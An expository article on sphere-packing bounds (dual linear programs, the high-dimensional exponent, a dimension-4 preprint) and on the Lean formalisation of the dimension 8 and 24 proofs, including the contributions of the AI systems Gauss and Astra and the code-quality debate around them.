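Universal optimality also has consequences for number theory. E8 and the Leech lattice have the smallest theta series, at every point of the imaginary axis, of all lattices of covolume 1 in their dimensions, because the energy of a lattice under a Gaussian is the value of its theta series at such a point, minus 1.

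### An uncertainty principle in dimension 12

Cohn connects the difficulty of finding magic functions with an uncertainty principle of Bourgain, Clozel and Kahane about signs. Suppose that f is not identically zero, that f and f̂ are zero or negative at the origin, and that they are nonnegative from distances r₁ and r₂ onwards. Then r₁r₂ cannot be arbitrarily small. Cohn and Gonçalves proved that in dimension 12 the exact limit is r₁r₂ = 2, which the function they built from a form of weight −4 attains. That nothing does better follows from E6. In dimension 12 the transform of a complex Gaussian has the factor −z⁻⁶, so the rule E6(−1/z) = z⁶E6(z) gives a summation formula with a reversed sign:

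f(0) − 504 Σ σ₅(n) f(√(2n)) = −f̂(0) + 504 Σ σ₅(n) f̂(√(2n)), over n = 1, 2, 3, ….

If f = f̂, this becomes f(0) = 504 Σ σ₅(n) f(√(2n)). Suppose that f were nonnegative beyond some radius less than √2. Then the left side is at most zero and the right side at least zero, so f vanishes at every √(2n). Stretching f slightly in either direction leaves the signs unchanged, so f also vanishes on a small interval around each √(2n). Far from the origin these intervals overlap, so f is zero outside some ball. Since f̂ = f, the transform is zero there too, which is possible only if f is zero everywhere.

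### Nearly optimal packings

The magic functions also constrain packings whose density is just below the maximum. Suppose a lattice in dimension 8 has shortest length at least √2 and density 1 − δ times that of E8. The terms that the linear programming proof drops then add up to exactly δ, so |g(x)| ≤ δ for every nonzero lattice vector x. For δ = 10⁻⁶, a vector close to √2 in length can exceed √2 by only about 0.00004, because g has slope −1/(30√2) there. Near the double roots, the bound on length is weaker, of order √δ, and since g decays exponentially, the estimate is useless at distances much beyond log(1/δ). *A quantitative stability result for the sphere packing problem* uses this kind of information to prove explicit theorems about both lattices and periodic packings. A nearly optimal lattice in dimension 8 or 24 is close to E8 or the Leech lattice. A nearly optimal periodic packing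 need not be close everywhere, but it looks like the lattice in some large window.

### The Fields Medal

Viazovska received a Fields Medal on 5 July 2022. In the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians, Cohn writes that the award recognised her solution of the packing problem in eight dimensions and further contributions to "related extremal problems and interpolation problems in Fourier analysis". The eight-dimensional result, which she proved alone, is the only packing result named. Universal optimality is one such extremal problem, and the formulas on the line and in dimensions 8 and 24 are interpolation results. The medal goes to up to four mathematicians every four years, none older than 40. Freibeger notes that Viazovska was the second woman to receive it, after Maryam Mirzakhani in 2014.

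## Why the method stops at dimensions 8 and 24

The linear programming bound applies in every dimension. Apart from the trivial case of dimension 1, mathematicians have found magic functions, which make the bound sharp, only in dimensions 8 and 24. In several other dimensions, they have proved that no magic function exists. The proofs use the dual linear program, whose solutions give a lower limit on the bounds obtainable from any auxiliary function. A failed search for a magic function would not be enough, because a longer search might find a better function.

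### Dual solutions

A dual solution in dimension d is a measure μ, a way of spreading mass over space, with two properties:

- μ has mass 1 at the origin, no other mass closer than r, and no negative mass anywhere;
- its Fourier transform μ̂ has no negative mass either, and has mass at least c at the origin.

Let f be any auxiliary function with f(x) ≤ 0 for |x| ≥ r and f̂(y) ≥ 0 for all y. Then

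f(0) ≥ ∫ f dμ = ∫ f̂ dμ̂ ≥ c f̂(0).

The signs work as in the proof for lattices, so f(0)/f̂(0) is at least c, and the density bound that f gives is at least c × vol B(r/2).

Placing mass 1 at each point of a lattice gives a dual solution. If the lattice has covolume V, Poisson summation gives c = 1/V, and the floor is the density of the lattice. For a periodic packing, μ records the differences between centres, averaged over all the centres, so every periodic packing also gives a dual solution. But a dual solution need not come from a packing, because the average number of neighbours at a given distance can be any nonnegative number, even if no arrangement of balls achieves it. If a dual solution gives a floor above the density of the best known packing, that packing has no magic function.

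*Linear Programming Bounds for Fibered Sphere Packings* (Salmon, 2026) proves that the best auxiliary function f and the best dual solution μ both exist and have the same value, provided that f may be any continuous integrable function. A packing therefore lacks a magic function exactly when some dual solution has a value greater than the packing's density. The best f must also vanish wherever the best μ has mass, which for E8 gives the roots at √(2k) again.

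### Cohn and Triantafillou's construction

Henry Cohn and Nicholas Triantafillou build dual solutions from modular forms. Jumagulov (2026), in *A dual linear programming bound for sphere packing in dimension 36*, restates their method and extends it to a higher dimension.

The group Γ0(N) consists of the maps (az + b)/(cz + d) in the modular group with c divisible by N. For N > 1 it does not contain S, but the map z → −1/(Nz) can take the place of S. Let F = a₀ + a₁q + a₂q² + … be a modular form of weight d/2 for this group, where d is now the dimension. Then

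F*(z) = i^(d/2) N^(−d/4) z^(−d/2) F(−1/(Nz)) = b₀ + b₁q + b₂q² + …

is another one. At distance √(2n) the complex Gaussian e^(πi|x|²z) equals qⁿ, so adding up its values there with weights aₙ gives F(z). The rule for its Fourier transform then leads to a summation formula, first for Gaussians and hence for every radial Schwartz function:

Σ aₙ f(√(2n)) = N^(−d/4) Σ bₙ f̂(√(2n/N)), over n = 0, 1, 2, ….

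With N = 1 and F = E4, this is Poisson summation over E8. For other forms there may be no lattice behind the formula, but it works just as well as a dual solution if

- a₀ = 1 and a₁ = … = aₘ₋₁ = 0 for some m, and
- none of the aₙ or bₙ is negative.

The mass outside the origin then starts at r = √(2m), and c = N^(−d/4) b₀. No auxiliary function can give a density bound below

b₀ N^(−d/4) × vol B(√(m/2)).

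E4, with m = 1 and b₀ = 1, gives the density of the E8 packing. The theta series of the Leech lattice, with m = 2, likewise gives the density of the Leech packing.

The last step is to choose F to make b₀ as large as possible. Since b₀ and all the other coefficients depend linearly on F, this is a linear program with finitely many unknowns and infinitely many inequalities. In dimension 36, Jumagulov takes N = 24 and m = 10 and searches a 29-dimensional part of the 72-dimensional space of forms of weight 18 for Γ0(24). With the inequalities imposed only for n up to 28, the computer returned a form whose coefficients bₙ were negative at n = 33 and at 44 later values of n up to 300. Adding those 45 inequalities and solving again in exact arithmetic gave a form with no negative coefficients up to n = 800, the end of the range checked.

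The sign of the remaining coefficients follows from their growth. Every modular form is the sum of an Eisenstein part, with coefficients given by divisor sums, and a cuspidal part. In weight 18 the Eisenstein coefficients are of order n¹⁷, while a theorem of Deligne limits the cuspidal ones to about n^(17/2). If the Eisenstein coefficients are positive, the sum is therefore positive once n is large enough. Here the Eisenstein coefficients have leading constants as small as 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, and with the usual estimate for the cuspidal part the argument would have worked only after n = 800. A sharper estimate lowered that threshold to 63.

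### "Not sharp" and "cannot certify"

If a dual solution's value exceeds the density of the best known packing, no auxiliary function can prove that packing optimal. The linear programming bound might still be sharp, because a denser packing that attains it might exist. Ruling this out requires another method that proves an upper bound below the dual solution's value.

In dimension 12, the linear programming bound is higher than the density of any packing. The best known packing there is the Coxeter–Todd lattice, with density 0.0495. Cohn and Triantafillou's dual solution has 1.686 times this value, so the linear programming bound is at least 0.0834. Cohn, de Laat and Salmon's three-point bound uses constraints on triples of centres as well as on pairs. It shows that no packing in dimension 12 has density above 0.0797, according to the table in Zubrilina (2026), *Improved lattice-packing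 bounds in small dimensions*.

The two bounds are much closer in dimension 16. The value r² = 3.02525931 from the earlier numerical work gives a density bound of about 0.0252, and the three-point bound is 0.024995, less than 1% lower.

Jumagulov lists the other known cases. Li's *Dual Linear Programming Bounds for Sphere Packing via Discrete Reductions* replaces space with a finite grid whose opposite edges are joined. Sampling an auxiliary function on the grid and summing its values at points that the joined edges identify gives an auxiliary function for the finite problem. A lower bound for the finite problem is therefore also a lower bound for the original one, and a computer can find it by solving an ordinary linear program. De Courcy-Ireland, Dostert and Viazovska extended the modular-form construction to dimension 6.

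| Dimension | Dual solution | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | Li | not sharp |
| 6 | Li; de Courcy-Ireland, Dostert and Viazovska | not sharp |
| 7, 9, 10, 11, 13 | Li | cannot certify the best known packing |
| 12 | Cohn and Triantafillou; Li | not sharp |
| 16 | Cohn and Triantafillou | not sharp |
| 20, 28, 32 | Cohn and Triantafillou | cannot certify the best known packing |
| 36 | Jumagulov | cannot certify the best known packing |

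In dimension 36, the dual solution shows that the linear programming bound is at least 32.91 times the density of the best known packing, Kschischang and Pasupathy's, which covers about 6 × 10⁻⁷ of space. Numerically, the bound is about 52 times that density. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from a weak bound and how much from a poor packing. The large factor makes it harder, not easier, to prove that the bound is not sharp, because no other known upper bound comes close.

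### Using more than pairs of centres

The linear program uses only the distances between pairs of centres, and adding more information can give stronger bounds. One way is to use three-point bounds, and another is to restrict the problem to lattices, as Zubrilina does.

Scale a lattice so that its shortest nonzero vectors have length 1, and suppose that two of its vectors v and w differ by twice a lattice vector, with v ≠ ±w. Then (v + w)/2 and (v − w)/2 are nonzero lattice vectors, so |v + w| and |v − w| are at least 2. Adding the squares gives |v|² + |w|² ≥ 4, so v and w cannot both be shorter than √2. This limits the number of short vectors, so f can be slightly positive just beyond distance 1, which weakens the bound by a known amount. In dimension 16 the resulting bound on lattice density is 0.0187, a quarter below the three-point bound but still above 0.0147, the density of the best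 known lattice, found by Barnes and Wall. The gain shrinks to 1.6% in dimension 23, and Zubrilina reports that it vanishes in large enough dimensions.

A third option is to prescribe part of the packing. Salmon considers packings in dimension 16 that consist of parallel copies of E8. One can build a magic function for this restricted problem from Viazovska's function g and use it to prove that the Barnes–Wall lattice is the densest packing of this kind.

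### Dimension 2

We already know the optimal packing density in the plane, but not whether the linear program can prove it. Numerical evidence led Cohn and Elkies to conjecture that it can, and in July 2026 Salmon still described sharpness in dimension 2 as a conjecture. Nobody has proved it by finding a formula for a magic function, or refuted it by finding a dual solution with a value above π/√12.

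The roots are easy to list. With covolume 1, the hexagonal lattice is its own dual up to a rotation, and its squared lengths are 2/√3 times the numbers a² + ab + b², which are

1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 12, 13, ….

In dimension 2, the squared lengths of the hexagonal lattice's vectors are 2/√3 times the numbers a² + ab + b², so they are not evenly spaced as they are in dimensions 8 and 24. A squared sine therefore cannot supply the roots, and the method lacks a replacement for it. A squared sine that vanished at every multiple of 2/√3 would also force roots at 2, 5, 6 and 8 times this number, where there are no lattice vectors. The numbers a² + ab + b² also get rarer as they grow, so the values and slopes at these lengths probably do not determine a function, whereas those at the lengths √(2n) do in dimensions 8 and 24.

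A solution in the plane would have consequences in higher dimensions. Salmon studies packings in dimension 6 made up of parallel copies of D4, the checkerboard lattice in four dimensions. The linear programming bound for these packings is sharp if and only if the bound in the plane is. Sharpness in the plane would also imply sharpness for packings in dimension 4 made up of parallel hexagonal lattices. The four-dimensional problem has additional structure, and Salmon suggests that it may be easier than the planar one.

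### High dimensions

As the dimension d grows, the greatest density Δ_d shrinks exponentially, so mathematicians compare upper bounds by the exponent α in 2^(−αd). Blichfeldt proved a bound with α = 0.5 in 1929. Kabatiansky and Levenshtein raised α to 0.59906 in 1978, and for the next 48 years new bounds improved only subexponential factors.

The Cohn–Elkies bound is never weaker than the 1978 bound, but it might have had the same exponent. *Fourier inequalities and sign uncertainty* (Edwin, 2025) recovers a result of Torquato and Stillinger that no auxiliary function can give a bound with an exponent above 0.7787.

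On 1 August 2026 OpenAI settled the matter. Write LP_d for the best bound on Δ_d that any auxiliary function can give. Chapter 1 of OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* proves that

(LP_d)^(1/d) → √(e/(2π)) ≈ 0.6577,

which corresponds to α = ½ log₂(2π/e) = 0.6044…. This is a better general upper bound than the one from 1978, though not by much, since the improvement amounts to a factor of 2 for every 187 dimensions. It is also the end of the road for the method. Any further progress on the exponent has to come from somewhere other than the Cohn–Elkies bound.

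According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, an internal version of its Astra model found the argument, and people used the same model to prepare the manuscript. Afkhami-Jeddi, Cohn and three co-authors had already conjectured the value in 2020, as Salmon (2026) recounts in *The half-rate linear programming bound for binary codes is 1/2 − 1/π*.

The proof that no auxiliary function does better starts from the difference u = f̂ − f, where f(0) = f̂(0) = 1 as usual. This function has four useful properties:

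- û = −u,
- u(0) = 0,
- u(x) ≥ 0 for |x| ≥ r, and
- the integral of u is û(0) = 0.

By the last property, the negative part of u has exactly half of the total mass, where mass means the integral of |u|. By the third property, all of this half lies within distance r of the origin. Cohn and Gonçalves had already connected functions of this kind with the packing bound. The new step is a theorem that, for any constant c < 1/π, the share of the mass within distance c√d of the origin is exponentially small in d. A ball of that radius therefore cannot contain half of the mass when d is large, so r is at least about √d/π.

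To turn this into a density, use Stirling's approximation, by which (d/2)! is roughly (d/(2e))^(d/2). With r = √d/π,

(vol B(r/2))^(1/d) ≈ (π × d/(4π²) × 2e/d)^(1/2) = √(e/(2π)).

The limit says little about small dimensions. In dimension 24, √d/π is only 1.56, while the true value of r is 2.

The proof of the theorem about mass uses the Mellin transform, which writes a radial function as a combination of complex powers of r. The Fourier transform then reflects the variable and multiplies by a quotient of gamma functions. The Mellin transform of u extends to a strip in the complex plane, where the total mass bounds it on one edge and the equation û = −u bounds it on the other. The maximum principle for complex functions interpolates between these bounds, and near the first edge the exponential rate is a positive multiple of log(π²c²), which is negative exactly when c < 1/π. OpenAI's *How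 the Ideas Came Together*, a narrative written by a model that had read the original reasoning, describes an earlier attempt that used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. That attempt reached only √(e/8), which gives the old exponent 0.7787 again, because it used the total size of u but not where u is negative.

The other half of the theorem needs auxiliary functions that come close to this limit. The construction starts from the Gaussian, whose mass in high dimensions is concentrated near distance √(d/(2π)) from the origin. Multiplying its Mellin transform by a suitable even factor keeps the Fourier symmetry and scales that distance by √(2/π), to √d/π. The ideal factor destroys the function's decay, so the proof uses a truncated version with corrections that restore the decay and the required signs.

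The packing exponent also appears in coding theory. *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres* (Salmon, 2026) computes the exact exponential rate of Delsarte's bound for spherical codes and obtains the packing exponent as the limit when the points of the code are allowed to be very close together.

### The gap below the upper bound

The best constructions have densities far below 2^(−0.6044d). If no further ball fits into a packing, doubling every radius covers all of space, so the density is at least 2^(−d). As Aubrun (2026) describes in *Sphere Packings in Higher Dimension (after Boaz Klartag)*, Rogers improved this bound by a factor proportional to d in 1947, and Klartag has now increased that factor to one proportional to d².

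Klartag's argument looks for an ellipsoid that contains no nonzero point of some lattice. Stretching it into a ball turns the lattice into a packing of density

2^(−d) × vol(ellipsoid)/covolume.

Klartag takes a random lattice and lets an ellipsoid change shape at random. Whenever its boundary meets a lattice point, that point stays on the boundary. An ellipsoid has d(d + 1)/2 adjustable parameters, so it can meet many lattice points before its shape is fixed, and by then its volume can reach a constant times d² covolumes. Abuya, Gargava and Zhao (2026), in *Stochastically evolving ellipsoids with symmetries*, add a factor of log log d in infinitely many dimensions, with an argument that Aubrun describes as AI-generated.

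None of this changes the exponent, which is still 1 for the constructions and 0.6044 for the upper bound. Nobody knows which is closer to the true value. Torquato and Stillinger conjecture that in high dimensions, pair statistics that pass the sign tests of the dual program belong to real, disordered packings. *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound on the Sphere Packing* (Vanoni, Guo and Torquato, 2026) describes statistics that pass these tests with exponent 0.6044. If actual packings had these statistics, the Cohn–Elkies bound would have the right exponent. Vanoni and colleagues acknowledge that constraints on three or more centres could rule this out. For lattices, Venkatesh conjectures that the best density exceeds 2^(−d) only by a polynomial factor, up to logarithms. The upper bound would then be exponentially too high for lattices.

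### Dimension 4

The best known packing in dimension 4 is the lattice D4, with density π²/16 ≈ 0.6169. Korkine and Zolotareff proved in 1872 that no lattice is denser. The linear programming bound is not sharp in this dimension, so a proof for all packings needs a different method. In September 2026, *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture* (Bhattacharjee, Bhattacharya and colleagues) announced such a proof, which uses geometry instead of Fourier analysis.

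The Voronoi cell of a centre is the region of space closer to it than to any other centre. For balls of radius 1 in D4, each cell is a regular 24-cell, a polytope with 24 octahedral faces, and its volume is 8. The preprint argues that no cell in any packing can be smaller. A unit ball has volume π²/2, so this minimum cell volume would directly give the density bound π²/16.

The argument depends on how many balls touch the central one. There can be at most 24, as Musin proved.

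- With 22 or fewer, the directions to the touching balls leave enough of the sphere uncovered that the cell must reach far out somewhere, and its volume is at least 8.046.
- With 23, a formula expresses the volume of the part of the cell within distance √(3/2) in terms of the angles between the touching balls. A computer-generated certificate, checked in exact arithmetic, shows that this part alone has volume at least 8.
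- With 24, the touching balls must be arranged as in D4, by a classification due to de Laat, Leijenhorst and de Muinck Keizer, and the cell is the 24-cell.

These cases cover cells whose neighbours all touch the central ball. In a general packing some neighbours are further away, and their directions can then be less than 60° apart. The proof reduces the general case to the touching case with a theorem that, for a fixed set of directions, the cell is smallest when every neighbour touches. Pulling neighbours inwards shrinks the cell, but it can also bring two of them closer together than a packing allows, so this reduction seems to need the most scrutiny. The preprint is more than 140 pages long, and dimension 4 is best regarded as open until specialists have checked it.

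## Checking the proofs by computer, 2024 to 2026

A computer has now verified every logical step of the proofs for dimensions 8 and 24. In March 2024, Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then a third-year undergraduate, began translating her proof for dimension 8 into Lean. In early 2026, Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., finished that translation and then produced one for dimension 24. Specialists have not yet checked the long preprint on dimension 4.

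Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Lean's main library, mathlib, has about two million lines, written by more than 600 people since 2017, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). A blueprint is an ordinary written proof, much more detailed than a journal would print, split into small statements that link to the matching Lean code. The placeholder "sorry" marks each missing proof in the code, and the formal proof is complete when no "sorry" is left.

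### Stating the theorem

In Lean, a sphere packing consists of a set of centres, a positive number called the separation, and a proof that any two different centres are at least that far apart. Each ball's radius is half the separation. The density and the sphere packing constant have the same definitions as on paper. Both can take any value from 0 to infinity, so the supremum that defines the constant exists without a proof that densities are at most 1.

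*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* states the main theorem as a single equation between the sphere packing constant in dimension 8 and the density of the E8 packing. A reader who trusts the kernel needs to check only this equation and the definitions it uses. The definitions need checking because the kernel cannot detect one that differs from what its author intended. The equation does not cover the uniqueness of the E8 packing.

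The formal version of the linear programming bound requires f(x) ≤ 0 for |x| ≥ 1, whereas g(x) ≤ 0 for |x| ≥ √2. The function to use is therefore f(x) = g(√2x). Its Fourier transform at the origin is ĝ(0)/16, so f(0)/f̂(0) = 16, and the bound is 16 × π⁴/6144 = π⁴/384. The summary in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* leaves out this rescaling.

### Contours made of rectangles

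Viazovska's proof deforms contours twice, once to connect the contour integrals for a and b with their sine formulas and once to show that â = a and b̂ = −b. On paper this takes a few lines, because Cauchy's theorem lets us change a path as long as the integrand has a complex derivative everywhere between the old path and the new one. It is harder in Lean, where the region between the paths must be defined formally. A general definition of the region inside a closed curve relies on the Jordan curve theorem. Hariharan notes that Thomas Hales formalised this theorem in 2007 in another system, HOL Light. Lean had no version of it when the project began, but mathlib did have Cauchy's theorem for rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides.

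Hariharan therefore changed the definitions of a and b. Viazovska does not specify the path from −1 to i, so Hariharan chose one that goes straight up to −1 + i and then right to i. The path from 1 to i is its mirror image. This makes each function a sum of six integrals instead of four. Deriving the sine formulas also requires shifting a vertical integration path that extends upward to infinity. Hariharan cut the region off at height m, applied the theorem for rectangles, and let m tend to infinity, which makes the integral along the top edge tend to zero.

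The Fourier transform requires more than rectangles, because z → −1/z bends their sides. It maps the segment from −1 to −1 + i to a quarter circle from 1 to (1 + i)/2, and the segment from −1 + i to i to a quarter circle from (1 + i)/2 to i. Completing the proof that â = a requires showing that the integral stays the same when these two arcs are replaced with the segments from 1 to 1 + i and from 1 + i to i.

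The region between the two paths touches the real line at 1, where the integrand is undefined. The integrand for a contains φ0(−1/(w − 1)), and φ0 is defined only on the upper half-plane. The integrand tends to zero as w approaches 1 along the arc or the segment because both meet the real line at a right angle. The imaginary part of −1/(w − 1) is Im(w)/|w − 1|², which tends to infinity along such paths. But along a circle tangent to the real line at 1, it stays constant, and φ0 need not decay.

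Hariharan considered approximating the arcs with ever smaller squares or with triangles, but expected both approaches to be difficult. The human team had no complete proof of this step when Gauss finished the project. Gauss's proof deforms the path within a wedge-shaped region using the Poincaré lemma, which here provides an antiderivative for the integrand, so the integral depends only on the endpoints.

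### Smaller steps that took work

Lean gives any integral that fails to converge the value 0. An inequality 0 ≤ f ≤ g therefore does not by itself imply that the integral of f is at most the integral of g, because the integral of g may diverge while the integral of f is positive. The estimates for the six integrals all needed separate proofs of convergence.

Hariharan also found a gap in the proof that a and b are Schwartz functions. Viazovska bounds their derivatives with respect to the distance r, but the definition requires bounds on derivatives in all eight coordinates. Mathlib already had a theorem implying that f(|x|²) is a Schwartz function on eight-dimensional space whenever f is a Schwartz function on the real line. This theorem doesn't apply directly, because the bounds hold only for nonnegative s = |x|². A function such as e^(−πs) decays quickly as s increases from 0, but grows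 exponentially as s decreases below 0. The project needed a version that requires decay only for s ≥ 0.

Even arithmetic with complex numbers caused delays. Lean's standard command for simplifying numbers could not prove that (1 + i)(1 + i·i·i) = 2. Heather Macbeth, Hariharan and Yunzhou Xie wrote a new command that splits such an expression into its real and imaginary parts and simplifies each.

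### Modular forms without contour integrals

The proof needs the fact that a few coefficients determine a modular form. Textbooks usually prove this by integrating f′/f around the boundary of the region |x| ≤ ½, |z| ≥ 1 to count zeros. Loeffler (2026), in *Formalizing modular forms*, explains that this is awkward in Lean because one has to describe the boundary by explicit formulas, say which points are inside it, and make detours around any zeros on it. For the full modular group, Chris Birkbeck and David Loeffler avoided contour integrals.

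Their argument first shows that no nonzero form f has negative weight k. Moving a point z into the region by a map (az + b)/(cz + d) never lowers its imaginary part, so |cz + d| ≤ 1. By the transformation rule, |f| is at least as large at the new point as at z. The largest value of |f| therefore occurs in the region, where the imaginary part is at least √3/2 and |q| ≤ e^(−√3π). As a function of q, |f| attains its maximum inside the unit disc, so f is constant by the maximum modulus principle. The only constant that satisfies the transformation rule is 0.

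The second ingredient is Δ, and the hard part is proving that Δ(−1/z) = z¹²Δ(z). Like Zagier, the project first established the transformation rule for E2. It then used DΔ/Δ = E2 to show that Δ(−1/z) and z¹²Δ(z) have the same logarithmic derivative. Their quotient is therefore constant, and it equals 1 at z = i.

If a modular form of weight below 12 has constant term zero, dividing it by Δ gives a form of negative weight, which must be zero. A form of weight below 12 is therefore determined by its constant term. Dividing by Δ also reduces higher weights to lower ones. In weight 2, a form f with constant term 1 would satisfy f² = E4 and f³ = E6, which would make Δ zero, so no such form exists.

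Standard textbook identities now have short formal proofs. Ramanujan's formula for DE4, for example, follows because DE4 − E2E4/3 has weight 6 and must be a multiple of E6, and comparing constant terms gives the factor −1/3. The team also proved that Δ = (E4³ − E6²)/1728 and derived formulas for the derivatives of the theta functions. The team's definition of E2 is already in mathlib.

### The inequalities and their signs

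For the last step, the team replaced Viazovska's interval arithmetic with an algebraic proof by Seewoo Lee, who joined the project in 2024. The maintainers expected this proof to be easier to formalise. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* adds that it was an opportunity to develop the theory of quasimodular forms in Lean. The code turns a form F into a function of a real variable t that equals F(it) for t > 0 and 0 otherwise. General lemmas then relate the sign of F on the imaginary axis to the sign of its Serre derivative.

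The text accompanying a formal proof can contain a sign error that would make a later step false, though the proof itself cannot. The project's paper, written after Gauss had finished, still has the plus sign that turns the formula for g into one for ĝ. The completed Lean proof must therefore use a minus sign or reverse the sign of b. The paper also states that φ0(it) + (36/π²)ψS(it) is positive, although its value at t = 1 is about −928. These errors and the missing minus sign that Appenzeller found in the blueprint are misprints that do not affect the theorem. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* reports that Math, Inc.'s systems can find and correct minor errors in papers, but gives no example from sphere packing.

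### Gauss finishes dimension 8

The team kept its code private until 13 June 2025, when Viazovska opened the project to volunteers at a workshop in Cambridge. In the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, the maintainers write that Math, Inc. contacted them that autumn and showed them that an early version of Gauss had filled 30 of the gaps marked "sorry", including a version of a contour integral that had held the team up for months. They say the company contributed some of these proofs to the project and then stopped communicating.

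On 30 January 2026 Jesse Han, chief executive of the company behind Gauss, met Hariharan in Pittsburgh and said that Gauss had finished the proof for dimension 8. The maintainers then examined the code privately. They checked that Gauss had not altered the definitions, that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, and that no code manipulated the checking process. David Renshaw also ran the proof through lean4checker, a separate checking program. The company and the maintainers announced the result together on 23 February.

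Gauss took five days to do work that the maintainers estimated would have taken people another six months with the tools they had. The run increased the project from about 20,000 lines of code to 80,000, and a later pass cut this to 60,000.

Gauss started from a detailed blueprint that divided the proof into small steps, and people had already chosen the definitions, the rectangular contours and Lee's approach to the inequalities. In *Discussion for Autoformalization*, a thread that Hariharan opened in 2026, Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said the company had left the blueprint unchanged and given Gauss no mathematical hints. A person did ask Gauss to move the code to a newer version of Lean, reorganise the files and correct the command for complex arithmetic. Birkbeck had another AI system list the new definitions. It found 161, and the ones Birkbeck looked at were mostly minor, such as a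 name for the right half of the complex plane.

The missing mathematics was still substantial. Gauss proved that the Fourier transform exchanges the contour integrals as required, including the step with the quarter circles. It also proved that the space of modular forms of a given weight is finite-dimensional for any finite-index subgroup of the modular group. The blueprint mentioned this as a corollary, but the packing theorem doesn't depend on it.

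### Dimension 24 from the paper alone

Gauss then formalised the proof for the Leech lattice, this time without a blueprint, while the maintainers were still examining the code for dimension 8. Poiroux told Scientific American that the company gave Gauss only the 2016 paper by Cohn and colleagues, which Gauss turned into about 120,000 lines of Lean. Math, Inc. says Gauss searched the literature when it needed other results.

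However, "from the paper alone" refers only to the written source and leaves out the Lean code that was already available. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, points out that the dimension 24 result builds on the one for dimension 8. Definitions of packings and densities, the linear programming bound and much of the theory of modular forms apply in both dimensions. The new work included the Leech lattice, the forms with Δ² in the denominator and the extra inequality below √2.

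| | Dimension 8 | Dimension 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Written source | the team's blueprint | the published paper and literature searches |
| Lean code at the start | about 20,000 lines | the work on dimension 8 |
| Time | 5 days | 1 to 2 weeks |
| New code | about 60,000 lines before trimming | about 120,000 lines |

The range for dimension 24 comes from two accounts by Math, Inc. The company's announcement says two weeks, while *Scaling up autoformalization* (Lichtman, 2026) says that Gauss formalized it in the week after dimension 8. The code for both dimensions peaked at 500,000 lines, and Gauss cut it to about 200,000 before release.

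### What the project was for

Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral supervisor, wrote that the formal proof on its own is "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The participants wanted to understand the argument better and build libraries that others could use. According to Avigad, some in the Lean community worried that Math, Inc. would present the result as a success for AI alone, which would have been unfair to the mostly early-career researchers who had done the groundwork. The project leaders also worried that, after what Matt Ballard called a "drive-by proving", nobody would have an incentive to revise the code if the company declared the project finished.

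Hariharan told Scientific American that a student had planned to base an undergraduate thesis on one part of the formalisation. Poiroux replied that Math, Inc. was a very small team that could not improve Gauss and collaborate on the project at the same time. The company had used dimension 8 as a test and was surprised to get a complete proof. Poiroux acknowledged that this might have looked like deliberate secrecy from outside, and said the company had not fully considered the consequences and would be more careful.

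The objection was not to AI in general, since the maintainers had already accepted code from several AI systems, and in December 2025 Hariharan and Viazovska publicly invited AI companies to take part. Understanding and libraries had not always been the project's only aims. In the 2025 thesis, Hariharan called it a challenge to the formalisation community, meant to push the capabilities of theorem provers with a recent result that had won a Fields Medal. Gauss met that challenge, but Avigad's point about libraries is harder to answer, because a proof can pass the kernel's checks and still be of little use to someone who needs one of its lemmas.

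Some proofs in the code from Gauss run to hundreds of lines, while others establish facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. The code often repeats a pattern of steps where a person would write one general lemma. It also proves special cases of theorems already in mathlib, such as the Fourier transform of a Gaussian of one particular width. Birkbeck found that the code included a new definition of the width of a cusp, a notion from the theory of modular forms, that was less general than the one in mathlib.

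OpenAI's proofs have the same problem as Gauss's. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) examined 96 Lean projects from OpenAI, whose bound for high dimensions also has a Lean-checked proof. Aryal calculated how much shorter each proof could be if every repeated piece were proved once and then reused. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving, compared with 73% for mathlib. The gap was smaller, 55% against 86%, for proofs that did not call automated tactics, so automation explains only part of it.

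### The clean-up

Math, Inc. promised to help revise the code and agreed on wording that credited the human team. Three days after the announcement, the main theorem in the project's principal branch still had "sorry" in place of a proof, because the maintainers had not merged Gauss's version. They are shortening and generalising it before merging it. In April 2026 Loeffler judged the quality of Gauss's code "not brilliant (but not terrible either)".

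The July 2026 conference version of the project's paper describes the clean-up as ongoing and states that generating the proof was easier than reducing it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. The team was still working out how closely Gauss had followed the blueprint, and left open the possibility of using new proofs for parts of the project. The human-led formalisation of Lee's two inequalities had yet to be added to the main code. Carnegie Mellon News' *AI Claimed to Verify a Proof; A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains* (2026) reported in September that the work was unfinished. Lean has checked the theorems in both dimensions, but the readable, reusable library the project set out to build is not yet complete.
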